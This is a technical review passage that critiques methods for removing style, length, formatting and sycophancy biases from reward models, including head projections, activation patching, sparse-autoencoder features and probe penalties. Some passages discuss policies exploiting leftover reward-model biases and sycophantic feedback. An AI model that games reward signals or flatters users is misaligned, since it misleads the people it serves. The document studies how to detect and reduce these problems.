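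The researchers used a separate set of 79 pairs to choose the strength α for each model. The values were 1.10 for two models, 1.25 for three, and 1.60, 1.75 and 2.50 for the others. Because all of these exceed 1, the edit does more than remove each direction's reward: it turns the reward into a penalty. The penalty is a quarter as large as the original reward at 1.25, and one and a half times as large at 2.50, the value for RM-Mistral.

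The algebra suggests why stronger edits did better. At α = 1, the sound and flawed answers in the fooled training pairs have the same average score, so the sound answers score higher on average only when α is above 1. Reversing the direction's effect in this way is a reasonable way to build a more accurate reward model, but it gives weaker evidence about representation. Successful removal suggests that the original model was getting its signal through a direction, while successful reversal may only mean that the direction helps to identify bad answers in the test set.

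The evidence that the edit preserves general ability has a related weakness. *HARVE* reports better results on the hard setting of RM-Bench, a test covering chat, code, maths and safety. This setting uses only comparisons in which the better response has the plainer style, according to *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers. HARVE's flaw directions overlap with a style direction, so a head that penalises them could improve on this test just by scoring polished responses lower. RM-Mistral had by far the largest gain, from 44.4% to 65.1%, and also the strongest reversal. Results on RM-Bench's easier settings, where better answers can have the more elaborate style, would show whether the edit had gone too far.

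### Do super-additive gains show interacting directions?

*HARVE* also makes a claim about representation. The researchers split each flaw direction v into a part along the style direction s and a perpendicular remainder u:

v = as + bu, with a² + b² = 1.

Removing the style direction lowered accuracy in the targeted categories by an average of 0.81 percentage points. Removing the remainders raised it by 5.32 points, and removing the full directions raised it by 16.67. The researchers call the last gain "super-additive" and conclude that the failures come from interacting directions.

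But a linear head adds up its inputs, so directions can't interact there. The larger gain has a simpler source. Removing v lowers a score by (w·v)(v·h), and substituting as + bu gives

(w·v)(v·h) = a²(w·s)(s·h) + b²(w·u)(u·h) + ab[(w·s)(u·h) + (w·u)(s·h)].

Removing s alone lowers the score by (w·s)(s·h), and removing u alone lowers it by (w·u)(u·h). Neither expression contains the terms in square brackets. Those terms come from multiplying out the product and would appear for any vector split into two perpendicular parts, whether or not the parts relate to style or legal flaws.

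These cross terms can account for the whole effect. Suppose that a = 0.6, b = 0.8, w·s = 5 and w·u = 0, and that a flawed answer lies 5 units further along u than the sound one but no further along s. Removing s doesn't change the score gap between the two answers, because they don't differ along s, and neither does removing u, because w·u = 0. But w·v = 3 and the answers differ by 4 along v, so removing v lowers the flawed answer's score by 12 points relative to the sound one's.

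The comparison is also the wrong test of additivity, because removing v deletes only one slanted line in the plane of s and u. Removing both parts together would require deleting the whole plane, which would change every score by exactly the sum of the separate changes. The same is true when the edit covers three or four flaw directions at once.

On the average pair used to compute v, removing v has exactly the same effect as the two separate removals added together. Test pairs differ from that average, so the cross terms can make the effect larger or smaller than that sum. Accuracy gains may also not add up because accuracy changes only when the winner changes. If a flawed answer leads by 3 points and each of two edits reduces the lead by 2, neither edit changes the winner alone, but together they do.

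Results from Liu and colleagues suggest that this matters in practice. They edited heads along one attribute's direction for each dataset, at strengths of 0.5 and 1. Doubling the strength raised the average gain from 1.3 to 7.7 points on RM-Bench, from 2.7 to 12.6 on a set of human preferences that conflict with style, and from 1.6 to 4.1 on JudgeBiasBench. Each edit used only one direction, so interactions between directions can't explain why the gains more than doubled.

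The experiments also don't show how many dimensions the flaws occupy. The edit removes three or four directions because the researchers chose three or four categories. Directions could still interact in earlier layers, where the network computes h, but removing them at the head can't show whether they do.

### Interpreting success and failure

When removal works on new pairs, those pairs differ consistently along v, and the head's response to the pairs comes from their difference along v. This is stronger evidence than a linear response to steering, because a random direction would fail the removal test. But it doesn't show that the model represents the concept as a single direction, because one direction is enough to cancel the average gap in any set of pairs, even a set that mixes several different things.

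For example, suppose that half of the "verbose" answers in a dataset contain padding, which moves h by (2, 0), and half contain useful detail, which moves it by (0, 2). With w = (−1, 3), padding lowers the reward by 2 points and detail raises it by 6, for an average verbosity bonus of 2. Removing the average direction changes w to (−2, 2). This doubles the penalty for padding to 4 points and reduces the reward for detail to 4, but the edit appears to have worked because the average bonus is now zero.

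A failed removal is harder to interpret, partly because it may mean only that the researcher chose the wrong direction. For example, Liu and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as a combination of learned features, with one feature assigned to each of seven attributes. They tried two directions for each attribute: the one the autoencoder uses to reconstruct the activations, and the covariance between the activations and the feature. Accuracy on the three benchmarks rose by only 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 points with the reconstruction directions, compared with 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points with the covariance directions.

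Removing Cov(h, z) from the head at full strength makes the edited score uncorrelated with a feature z on the data used to compute the covariance, because the covariance between that score and z is w′·Cov(h, z). Removing another direction doesn't guarantee this. For a concept with two labels, Cov(h, z) points along the difference of means, so the difference of means is a better choice for removal than a classifier's weights.

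Results from Liu and colleagues suggest that a better direction might help with sycophancy. They trained two small language models against RM-Mistral, using either its original head or one edited for several attributes. An AI judge's average sycophancy rating was 0.08 with the original head and 0.04 with the edited one for one language model, and 0.11 and 0.03 for the other. Quality ratings were similar or better with the edited head. However, the sycophancy ratings were low to begin with, and the combined edit makes it hard to tell which direction helped.

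Removing a bias at the reward head also doesn't guarantee success in training, because a language model can exploit whatever other biases remain. Lamparth and colleagues trained a model with an explicit length penalty, a different method with the same aim as projection. The average response shortened from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%.

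When a removal fails, a researcher can narrow down the cause without another intervention by computing how far the answers in each new pair differ along v and how much that difference contributes to the score gap. If the differences vary in sign, v doesn't track the concept consistently. If they are consistent but contribute little, the bias reaches the head through other directions. If they contribute a lot but removing v also lowers accuracy on unrelated pairs, v also carries useful information.

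## Interventions in the earlier layers of reward models

Editing the reward head changes how the score depends on the final hidden state, but it can't show how the network computed that state. To study that computation, a researcher has to intervene in an earlier layer and run the remaining layers to see how the score changes.

Suppose a researcher adds αv to the last token's residual stream partway through a 32-layer model. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so αv itself survives to the end and contributes α(w·v) to the score, as it would at the head. The later layers also take the altered stream as input, and their outputs may change. Leaving aside the final normalisation,

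Δr = α(w·v) + w·(total change in the later layers' outputs).

The first term, α(w·v), repeats what the cosine already shows, while the second shows whether the rest of the network uses the direction. For example, when a later layer turns length into a separate "padded" signal, the first term can be zero while the second is large. Subtracting the first term from the measured change gives the second.

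When v is added at an earlier layer, the reward is no longer guaranteed to change linearly with the dose, because the attention and MLP steps in later layers are nonlinear. A linear change over a wide range of doses would therefore be some evidence that later layers respond linearly to v. Small doses still produce nearly linear changes for any direction, so the experiment needs random directions as a control. The slope can also differ between responses, so adding the same vector to two answers can change which one gets the higher reward.

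The choice of which tokens to edit also matters. At the head, only the last token affects the score, but in an earlier layer, later attention steps can still draw on every token. Editing only the last token may therefore leave most of the information about a concept in place.

### Attribution and activation patching

Nadaf compared two ways of measuring how much each part of a reward model contributes to its score. Attribution needs no intervention. Because the final stream is a sum, the score splits into

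r = w·h_embed + Σ (w·attn_ℓ + w·mlp_ℓ) + b,

where h_embed is the original token vector, and attn_ℓ and mlp_ℓ are the outputs of the two steps in layer ℓ. (As in the rest of the library, this absorbs the final normalisation into w.) The attribution of a component is its term in the sum. Like cosine alignment, it depends only on what lies along w.

Activation patching is an intervention that replaces one component's output on the preferred response with its output on the rejected response. A large change in the score suggests that the score depended on the component's original output.

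Skywork and ArmoRM each have 32 layers with two steps per layer, which makes 64 components. Nadaf patched all of them for one preference pair in each of three categories, then computed the rank correlation between the size of a component's attribution and the size of its patching effect.

| Reward model | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | −0.445 | −0.255 | −0.067 | −0.256 |
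| ArmoRM | −0.282 | +0.125 | +0.075 | −0.027 |

These correlations would be strongly positive if attribution were a good guide to causal importance. On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs had the highest attributions (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points), but the largest patching effects came from the first MLP (30.31), the second MLP (11.53) and the first attention step (6.09). On the correctness pair, attention steps in the middle layers had the largest effects. The attribution pattern is well supported, because the last MLP was among the top ten components for at least 192 of 200 pairs in every category that Nadaf tabulated, on both models.

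Nadaf explains the mismatch by redundancy. If a late MLP's output changes, parallel paths can compensate, whereas later layers can't recover what an early layer failed to provide. This is plausible for many components, but it can't explain a near-zero effect for the last MLP, because only the normalisation and the head come after it. Replacing its output at the last token with its output at the other response's last token should therefore change the score by roughly the difference between the two attributions, and 5.60 appears to be that difference.

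A more likely explanation is that the patch never reached the last token. The two responses in a pair usually differ in length, and the library copies activations position by position until the shorter one ends. If the preferred response is longer, its final tokens keep their own activations. Patching the last MLP then has exactly zero effect, because no attention step remains to carry changes from other tokens to the last one. Patches to the MLPs just before it can affect the last token only through the one or two remaining attention steps. If the preferred response is shorter, its last token receives an activation from the middle of the other response instead of from its end. Nadaf doesn't report the lengths of these responses, so the cause remains uncertain, but repeating the patch with the two last tokens aligned would settle it.

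Misaligned positions could also inflate the effects of early layers. The fortieth word of one answer is unrelated to the fortieth word of another, so after a patch to the first MLP, a token's vector combines one word's embedding with the first layer's response to an unrelated word. The patch changed the score by 30 points, almost five times Skywork's average gap of 6.4 on helpfulness pairs. A patch that only removed the preference would change the score by about the size of that gap. This one probably made the answer look garbled, which would affect any model that processes text, so the large change is weak evidence of where Skywork computes helpfulness.

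Patching works better on matched inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends using inputs that differ in a controlled way, patching unrelated states as a control, and testing on new examples. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), which studies how language models decide to cite a source, used only examples with the same template and limited its token-level patches to the part of the prompt that differed. For reward models, a researcher could write answers of equal length that differ in a word or two, such as "certainly" in one and "possibly" in the other.

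Each correlation also comes from only one pair, and its p-value treats the 64 components as independent observations, so even a low p-value wouldn't show that the result holds for other pairs. ArmoRM's ordinary correlation for correctness is +0.42, but its rank correlation is only +0.125. Nadaf attributes this gap to a few extreme components and acknowledges the limit of using one pair. A full patching pass takes about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, so 50 pairs would take roughly a day.

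Attribution and causal importance can differ, because early layers can affect the score through later ones without writing anything along w. But these three pairs don't show that the two are unrelated or negatively related in reward models generally.

### Suppressing formatting features

*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extensive experiment, which edited the early layers of reward models to reduce their preference for answers with Markdown formatting, such as bold text, headings and bullet points. GPT-4.1 mini wrote answers in Markdown and then removed the markup without changing the wording. Filtering left 500 pairs covering code, maths, reasoning and chat. These pairs isolate formatting better than most, because the two answers hardly differ in length or content.

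Instead of averaging the differences into one direction, they used sparse autoencoders that other researchers had already trained on the language model Llama-3.1-8B. An autoencoder of this kind approximates a token's activation as

h ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(h)dⱼ + constant,

where each dⱼ is a learned direction and fⱼ(h) is how strongly that feature is active. The dictionary for each layer has 131,072 features, but only about 34 to 50 are active at a time in the layers used here. This lets bold text, headings and code blocks have separate directions, whereas a difference of means blends them into one.

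The method has three steps:

1. Run both versions of each answer through the reward model and record every feature's average activation over the tokens.
2. Rank the features by how much more active they are on Markdown, favouring those whose difference varies little between pairs, and keep the top ten across layers 0 to 9.
3. When scoring new answers, set those ten features to zero and replace the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction.

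Sun and colleagues tested six Llama-based reward models on RM-Bench. The better answer has the more elaborate style in the Easy split, both answers have the same style in the Normal split, and the worse answer has the more elaborate style in the Hard split. A model that judged only content would score about the same on all three. The table also includes a simpler edit, described below, that subtracts the average difference between Markdown and plain text.

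| Reward model | Original: Easy / Normal / Hard | Ten features suppressed | Mean difference subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 88.9 / 74.9 / 47.3 | 83.9 / 74.1 / 56.5 | 20.8 / 54.0 / 81.5 |
| QRM | 87.8 / 73.4 / 47.5 | 81.1 / 71.2 / 54.9 | 46.8 / 46.4 / 49.6 |
| URM | 83.9 / 73.7 / 53.7 | 78.3 / 73.0 / 61.0 | 20.3 / 54.2 / 80.9 |
| AllenAI, base Llama | 85.5 / 73.3 / 51.0 | 81.3 / 71.8 / 54.4 | 43.1 / 48.7 / 55.7 |
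| AllenAI, instruct Llama | 90.7 / 75.8 / 43.8 | 87.1 / 75.1 / 50.1 | 65.1 / 60.9 / 52.6 |
| Tulu 3 | 91.9 / 73.8 / 33.9 | 86.4 / 73.6 / 44.2 | 53.9 / 48.6 / 44.4 |

Suppressing ten features raised Hard accuracy by an average of 7.3 percentage points and lowered Easy accuracy by 5.1, while Normal accuracy fell by only 1.0. We would expect this pattern if the edit removes a preference for formatting and leaves the judgement of content mostly intact. The average gap between Easy and Hard shrank from about 42 points to 30, so most of the style preference remained. Some of the remainder may be a preference for length, which these features weren't chosen to capture.

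The result is reasonable evidence that the model uses the representation, because the change could affect the score only through later layers. The result also generalised in two small tests. On a reward model built on Gemma 2, Hard accuracy rose from 39.1% to 44.8% and Normal accuracy barely changed. On 200 maths and coding pairs, adding polite phrases to the wrong answers lowered Skywork's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and suppressing politeness features raised it to 66.0%.

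However, besides turning off ten features, the edit replaces each activation with its reconstruction, which introduces the autoencoder's error. In layers 0 to 9, reconstruction alone changed Skywork's scores by an average of 0.65 to 1.14 points, depending on the layer. Reconstructing the activations without suppressing any features would show how much of the accuracy change comes from this error. Suppressing ten other equally active features would test whether the choice of features matters.

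The features aren't perfectly specific to formatting either. One is active on headings and code blocks, but its automatically generated description is about software installation and usage, so suppressing it may also remove some information about content.

Applying the features found on Skywork to the other models gave mixed results. On Tulu 3, Hard accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but Easy accuracy fell from 91.9% to 54.2% and Normal accuracy from 73.8% to 63.4%. Sun and colleagues suggest that the models share early representations of formatting but use them differently when scoring, which would illustrate the difference between representing a concept and using it. Reconstruction error could also have contributed to these results.

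### Where formatting features appear

Most of the 100 highest-ranked formatting features were in layers 1 to 3. Sun and colleagues conclude that reward models encode formatting early. They searched only layers 0 to 9, because the autoencoders reconstructed later layers poorly, so this result can't rule out formatting features there.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) searches the whole network for individual neurons whose activation at the last token correlates with length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text or overlap with the prompt. In both reward models studied, these neurons are mostly in early layers, except for those correlated with prompt overlap in FsfairX.

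They then set the selected neurons to their median values. Any two responses then have the same values at those neurons, so no difference between the responses can pass through them. The effects were small. For a 2-billion-parameter GRM model, changing 1.7% of the neurons raised RM-Bench Hard accuracy from 45.7% to 47.6% and lowered Easy accuracy from 86.7% to 86.2%. For FsfairX, changing only 0.085% of the neurons lowered Hard accuracy from 49.8% to 49.0%.

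Finding a correlated neuron in an early layer doesn't show that the score depends much on it. The selected neurons may carry little of the signal, or other neurons may carry the same information. Early layers are likely to represent Markdown anyway, since the markup is visible in the tokens.

### Subtracting the mean difference

Sun and colleagues also tried the simpler edit in the last column of the table. At each target layer ℓ, they computed the mean difference between Markdown and plain activations,

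d_ℓ = average of (h_Markdown − h_plain),

and subtracted it from the activations of every response. Average accuracy over the three splits fell to between 47.6% and 59.5%, where guessing would give 50%. They attribute the collapse to entangled representations: the mean difference contains information about quality as well as formatting, so subtracting it damages both. They conclude that sparse features are "a prerequisite for effective debiasing".

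Entanglement alone can't explain the collapse. Let A and B be two responses' activations and g the rest of the network. If g were linear apart from a constant, then

g(A − d) − g(B − d) = g(A) − g(B).

As at the head, subtracting d would leave every ranking unchanged, even if d consisted entirely of information about quality. The rankings changed, so the later layers must have responded nonlinearly. To a first approximation, the gap between the scores changes by

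−(∇g(A) − ∇g(B))·d,

which depends on how much the slope along d differs between the two responses.

This shows that subtracting a constant is a poor way to remove a concept. Subtracting d from both responses leaves the difference between them at that layer intact, whereas setting a neuron to the same value in both removes the difference in that neuron. It doesn't show that the model represents formatting nonlinearly, because every layer contains a normalisation and a large enough random vector would probably change rankings too.

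Subtracting d from a Markdown answer's activations makes them resemble those of plain text on average, but subtracting it from a plain answer's activations shifts them just as far, even though there is no formatting to remove. Suppressing sparse features avoids this because a feature that is inactive on plain text is already at zero.

Repeating the subtraction at several layers makes the problem worse. The residual stream carries earlier outputs forward, so the difference measured at layer 3 already includes much of the difference from layer 2. In the simplest case, early processing adds a formatting signal c to the stream and no later layer changes it. The mean difference is then c at every layer, and subtracting it at all ten layers from 0 to 9 subtracts 10c in total. This leaves −9c in a Markdown answer, which started with c, and −10c in a plain answer, which started with zero. Subtracting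 this much could easily push the activations outside their normal range.

### A reversed preference for formatting

After the subtraction, Skywork's average accuracy was near chance at 52.1%, but it was right on only 20.8% of Easy comparisons and 81.5% of Hard ones. It chose the more plainly styled answer about 80% of the time in both splits. The edit seems to have turned a preference for elaborate style into a stronger preference for plain style.

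The same edit to an earlier layer can reverse a bias in one reward model and erase it in another. As a toy example, suppose x measures formatting, with x = 0 for a plain answer and x = 1 for a Markdown one, and later layers add |x| to the score. Markdown then gets one extra point. Subtracting 3 from x for both answers gives −3 and −2, so the plain answer gets 3 points and the Markdown answer gets 2. If the later layers added max(0, x) instead, both answers would get 0 points after the subtraction, and formatting would no longer affect the score.

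Reversal explains only part of the result, even for Skywork. Normal accuracy, which is measured on pairs of answers in the same style, fell from 74.9% to 54.0%, so the edit also damaged the model's judgement of content. A style preference can change without such damage. Shinoda and colleagues tested a correction that estimates how FsfairX's scores depend on length and subtracts that part from the final score, leaving the network's internal computation unchanged. Easy accuracy fell from 88.4% to 59.6% and Hard accuracy rose from 49.8% to 80.1%, but Normal accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 74.1%.

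Only URM reverses as clearly as Skywork, but its developers fine-tuned it from a Skywork model, so it isn't an independent case. QRM, which also has a Skywork backbone, fell to near chance on all three splits. AllenAI's instruct model kept a weaker preference for elaborate style, and its accuracy on safety questions fell only from 91.6% to 84.7%.

### Comparison with edits at the head

Mean-difference directions have worked much better at the reward head than in earlier layers. When Fein and colleagues projected out a length direction at the head, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than a point. *HARVE* edited the head of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B using averages of activation differences, without a sparse autoencoder, and raised RM-Bench Hard accuracy from 54.7% to 61.2%. The 54.7% baseline differs from the 47.3% in the table, probably because the two papers average the test's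 domains differently.

Liu and colleagues used an autoencoder to identify attributes but edited the head along ordinary covariance directions. Combining several of these edits raised Hard accuracy by an average of 8.3 points across five models, slightly more than the 7.3 points from suppressing sparse features in a different set of models. Reducing bias therefore does not always require sparse directions, though they may still help in early layers.

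The head edits differ from the failed subtraction in several ways, so comparing them does not show why the subtraction failed. Projection removes each response's own component along the direction, while subtraction removes a fixed amount. Projection is also applied only once, at the last token, with no nonlinear layer after it. The comparison with sparse features has the same weakness, because suppression also removes an amount that depends on the activation. The subtraction may have performed poorly because it removed a fixed amount or was applied repeatedly, rather than because it used a mean direction.

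A fairer experiment would apply every edit at a single early layer, say layer 3. With v as the unit vector along d and μ as the average of v·h on plain text, the mean-direction edit would be

h′ = h − (v·h − μ)v.

This sets every activation's component along v to the plain-text average, which removes the differences between responses along that direction without moving the activations of plain answers far. The researcher would compare it with sparse-feature suppression, constant subtraction at strengths from 0.1d to d, and subtraction of random vectors of the same lengths.

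If entanglement caused the collapse, the mean-direction edit should lower Normal accuracy even when applied at only one layer, while sparse-feature suppression should not. If the dose caused it, the mean-direction edit should narrow the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy with little change in Normal accuracy. Constant subtraction should then do serious damage only at high strengths, and random vectors of the same length might do similar damage.

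New pairs of responses with the same wording, one in Markdown and one in plain text, would test the reversal directly. If the original multi-layer subtraction reverses Skywork's preference for formatting, the edited model should score the plain version higher. If the single-layer edit closed the score gap between the two versions without lowering Normal accuracy, that would be good evidence that later layers get most of their formatting signal through one direction at the edited layer.

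## Reward models built from linear features

Researchers can build a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of named features and measure how well it ranks responses. If it does as well as an ordinary reward model, those features must contain the information needed to judge preferences, in a form that a linear readout can use. That would be true even if ordinary reward models compute their scores some other way.

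Ordinary reward models also have a linear head, so good accuracy from one is unsurprising if training can change the layers below it. To learn how a language model represents concepts, researchers need features that stay fixed during preference training and are correctly labeled.

### SARM: a weighted sum of sparse features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, describe a reward model called SARM. They built the largest version from Llama 3 8B in four steps:

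1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle layer, using 50 million sequences of web text. They used only the last token of each sentence, hoping to get features that describe whole sentences instead of single words. The dictionary has 65,536 features, and the 192 most active ones are kept for each input.
2. They discarded the layers above the middle one, along with the half of the autoencoder that reconstructs activations. The remaining half, the encoder, turns the response's last-token activation into feature strengths zᵢ.
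3. They added a head with one weight per feature, so that r = Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ.
4. They trained the head and the layers below the encoder on about 80,000 preference pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The encoder stayed frozen.

This score is linear in the features but not in the activation x that enters the encoder, because the set of active features changes from one response to the next. For a fixed active set A, with eᵢ as the encoder's weights for feature i and c as a constant,

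r = (Σ_{i∈A} wᵢeᵢ)·x + c.

The linear head depends on which features are active in a response, so, as with ArmoRM, there is no single direction to compare with a concept. High accuracy would therefore show that preference is linear in a large, nonlinear expansion of the activation, which is a weaker claim than linearity in the activation itself.

The table gives overall scores on RewardBench 2.

| Model | Parameters | Score |
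|---|---|---|
| SARM-4B | 4.3B | 73.6 |
| SARM-4B, autoencoder trained on all tokens | 4.3B | 71.5 |
| SARM-4B, random layer in place of the encoder | 4.3B | 68.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B-v0.2 | 7.5B | 71.8 |
| ArmoRM | 7.5B | 66.5 |
| SARM-3B | 2.7B | 64.2 |
| SARM-2B | 2.0B | 62.5 |

Skywork is the most useful comparison because its developers released the preference data that SARM was trained on. SARM-4B scores 1.8 points higher with about half the parameters. Most of that lead comes from one of the six categories, Ties, which tests whether a model treats several correct answers alike. On the other five, SARM-4B averages 72.4 and Skywork averages 71.7. Fein and colleagues report that a newer Skywork model leads the benchmark, so SARM doesn't beat every ordinary reward model. But it shows that a reward model can have a sparse bottleneck without losing accuracy.

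The result is weaker evidence of what Llama represented before preference training, because the layers below the encoder were free to change and nothing in the loss required the features to keep their old meanings. With a random layer of the same size in place of the encoder, the model still scored 68.4, more than ArmoRM. The pretrained features therefore add about 5 points, but most of the accuracy doesn't depend on them. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether the random layer was frozen. If it wasn't, it could have learned useful features. Two further runs would help, one that trains only the head and one that puts an ordinary linear head on the same half-depth network.

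The extended version of the SARM paper varies the design of the 3-billion-parameter model. Reading from layer 7 gives a score of 36.2, layer 10 gives 53.6, layer 14 gives 62.5 and layer 28, the last, gives 62.9. Cutting the network at an earlier layer also leaves fewer layers to train, so these scores don't show where preference information is in the original model. Sparsity has little effect on the score, which is 62.0 with 48 active features and 62.9 with 240.

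### Changing the weight of one feature

A developer can edit SARM by changing a weight. Multiplying wᵢ by a constant m changes the score by

Δr = (m − 1)wᵢzᵢ.

The change is zero where feature i is inactive and varies among responses where the feature is active. Unlike steering at an ordinary head, it can therefore change which response scores higher.

Zhang and colleagues tried this with one safety feature. They chose it using a score from *SAFER* (2025) that ranks a reward model's features by how differently they activate on chosen and rejected responses to safety prompts. After they changed the feature's weight, the scores of preferred responses to new safety prompts rose, while the scores of all other responses barely changed.

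The formula guarantees that some scores will change, so what matters is which ones. The feature was evidently active on many good responses to safety prompts that were not used to select it, and inactive on most other text. This is evidence that the feature is selective, but a feature for the stock phrases of a polite refusal would produce the same result. The comparison group also combines bad responses to safety prompts with all responses from the other categories, so a change in the bad responses' scores could be hard to see. If those scores rose too, the edit would do little to help the model rank good responses above bad ones. Zhang and colleagues report the score distributions, but not whether accuracy on safety improved.

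### SparseRM: projections from a frozen model

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the language model frozen, so it better tests what the model already represents. The main experiments use layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B-it and a sparse autoencoder that other researchers had trained.

1. For each feature, they computed how often it was active on preferred responses and on rejected ones. They kept the 128 features that most favoured preferred responses and the 128 that most favoured rejected ones.
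2. They took the dot product of the last-token activation with the dictionary direction dⱼ of each of these 256 features.
3. They trained a small network to turn these 256 numbers into a score, with a loss that penalises any pair in which the preferred response doesn't lead by a set margin.

The first two steps summarize the activation linearly, but the third passes that summary through a scoring network with a hidden layer of 512 units, so the reward isn't a weighted sum of the projections. If the head were linear, SparseRM would be an ordinary reward head confined to a 256-dimensional subspace, since Σⱼ cⱼ(dⱼ·x) = (Σⱼ cⱼdⱼ)·x. The paper doesn't compare a linear head with the hidden-layer version, which would show how much of the accuracy depends on nonlinearity.

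With roughly 1,000 training pairs per task, SparseRM was more accurate than four fine-tuned reward models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and more accurate than most of them on two safety datasets. It has 0.13 million trainable parameters, compared with 39 to 108 million for the others. The next table shows its accuracy with different inputs to the scoring network.

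| Input | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projections onto chosen directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Projections onto random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Strengths of the chosen features | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
| Whole activation vector | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

The chosen projections do about as well as the whole activation vector, so they keep nearly everything the scoring network can use for these tasks. Random directions come close, though, because a few hundred random projections roughly preserve the distances between activations. Choosing the directions removes between a fifth and a third of the errors that random directions leave. That helps, but it doesn't show that these 256 directions are the units in which Gemma represents preference. The tasks are also narrow. Telling a safe answer from an unsafe one may need much simpler information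 than judging which of two decent essays is better.

Liu, Li and colleagues argue that sparse directions generalize better to new kinds of text. When they used each reward model to filter training data for a language model, SparseRM led to results 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points better than the reward model that used the whole activation vector.

### Were the feature labels tested?

To label SARM's features, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o passages that activate a feature and asked it to explain what they had in common. The prompt also asks for a consistency rating from 1 to 5, but it includes no passages on which the feature is inactive. The researchers did not check whether the label predicts the feature's activity on new text, or write new passages to fit the label.

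Some of the published examples fit their labels poorly. One of three passages for "ethical considerations" is a routine closing line inviting further questions. A sentence about reusable, modular code appears under both "calculations and programming" and "general advice". The published weights have sensible signs, positive for maths and ethics and negative for insults and criminal advice, but a feature for polite sign-offs could also earn a positive weight, so the signs don't confirm the labels. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoder's training doesn't guarantee features that match human concepts.

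If a feature's label describes meaning, the label should also hold when the text is reworded. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) notes that neither SARM nor SAFER addressed how robust a reward model is to changes that preserve meaning.

SparseRM takes its feature descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public website. The extended version of *SparseRM* (2025) counts four of the top ten TruthfulQA features as directly related to judging correctness. Their descriptions are concluding statements, negation or disagreement, joking, and untrue remarks. Concluding statements and joking are only loosely related to correctness, and the paper reports no intervention on any of the four features.

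Another problem with SparseRM is that its labels describe when a feature is active, but its scoring network receives dot products with dictionary directions, which are usually nonzero even when the feature is off. These dot products predict preferences about 2 points better than the feature strengths do, so some of the useful signal is in a part of the input that the labels don't describe.

Riggs and Brinkmann tested feature labels more directly in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained autoencoders on six layers of an ordinary 7-billion-parameter reward model, found features that affected the reward, and guessed what each one represented. They then wrote new responses to fit each guess and deleted the features to see whether the reward changed as expected.

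One group of features seemed to respond to phrases such as "You're right" and "I stand corrected". Adding such phrases to an answer raised its reward considerably, and deleting three of the features partly reversed the increase. Deleting features for repeated text affected exact repeats most, paraphrases slightly and the controls not at all. Other guesses failed. From examples alone, several features seemed to represent the names of films and famous people, but Riggs couldn't get prompts based on that idea to work and now suspects that they respond to items in a list.

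The reward model was weak, and some test responses were unlike anything in its training data. Still, deleting a feature from an existing reward model, as SteerRM also did, gives evidence of what that model uses. Even if their labels are accurate, SARM and SparseRM can't provide this evidence for ordinary reward models.

### Subtracting a sycophancy probe

An earlier attempt kept the original reward and added a single linear feature. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a linear probe on a reward model's activations to give a response a sycophancy score S, then used

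R̂ = R − λS

as the new reward. Their main experiment used UltraRM, a reward model built on Llama 2 13B. They had about 400 labelled examples, a fifth of which they held back for testing. A probe at layer 16 classified 94% of the test examples correctly.

Training the probe only on survey questions, where the sycophantic answer is the one that agrees with the user, taught it to penalise all agreement. To correct this, Papadatos and Freedman added questions about whether a film review was positive or negative, and labelled an answer sycophantic only if it agreed with a user who was wrong. They also added open-ended questions and feedback on poems.

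To test the new reward, they asked the language model OpenChat-3.5 to comment on 300 poems. Each prompt had three versions, in which the user liked the poem, disliked it, or gave no opinion. For each version, they sampled up to 32 comments and kept the one with the highest reward. GPT-4 then judged whether the comment written for a user with an opinion was more positive than the one written for a user who gave none. The "positivity gap" is how often this happened when the user liked the poem minus how often it happened when the user disliked it. A model that ignored the user's opinion would have a gap near zero, and a fully sycophantic one would have a gap of 100 points.

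As the number of samples grew, selecting by the plain reward widened the gap, while selecting by R̂ narrowed it. Papadatos and Freedman set λ so that the penalty varied about 0.75 times as much as the reward between comments on the same poem. If the probe's output had been pure noise, selection would have favoured high-reward comments at roughly 80% of the original strength (1/√(1 + 0.75²)), so the gap should still have widened. The probe must therefore have picked up something related to sycophancy.

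The probe may not have detected sycophancy itself. In the poem examples used to train it, the sycophantic comment shares the user's view and the other comment is neutral. A probe that detected strong opinions of any kind would fit those examples, and choosing blander comments would also narrow the gap. The probe did score sycophantic answers higher on political questions it had not been trained on, but a probe that detected agreement would do the same. The paper doesn't measure whether the selected comments were still useful.

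Even a perfect probe would show only that sycophancy can be read from the activations. Suppose a flattering comment has a reward of 5.0 and a candid one has 4.8, only because the flattering one is better written. If the probe scores them 2 and −3, subtracting λ = 0.1 times each score gives new rewards of 4.8 and 5.1. The candid comment now ranks higher, although flattery had no effect on the original reward.

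A second reward model, Starling-RM, gave a similar result. On 100 poems, selecting feedback by its plain reward already reduced sycophancy, and subtracting the probe's score reduced it further. The penalty therefore worked even on a reward model that showed no preference for sycophantic feedback.

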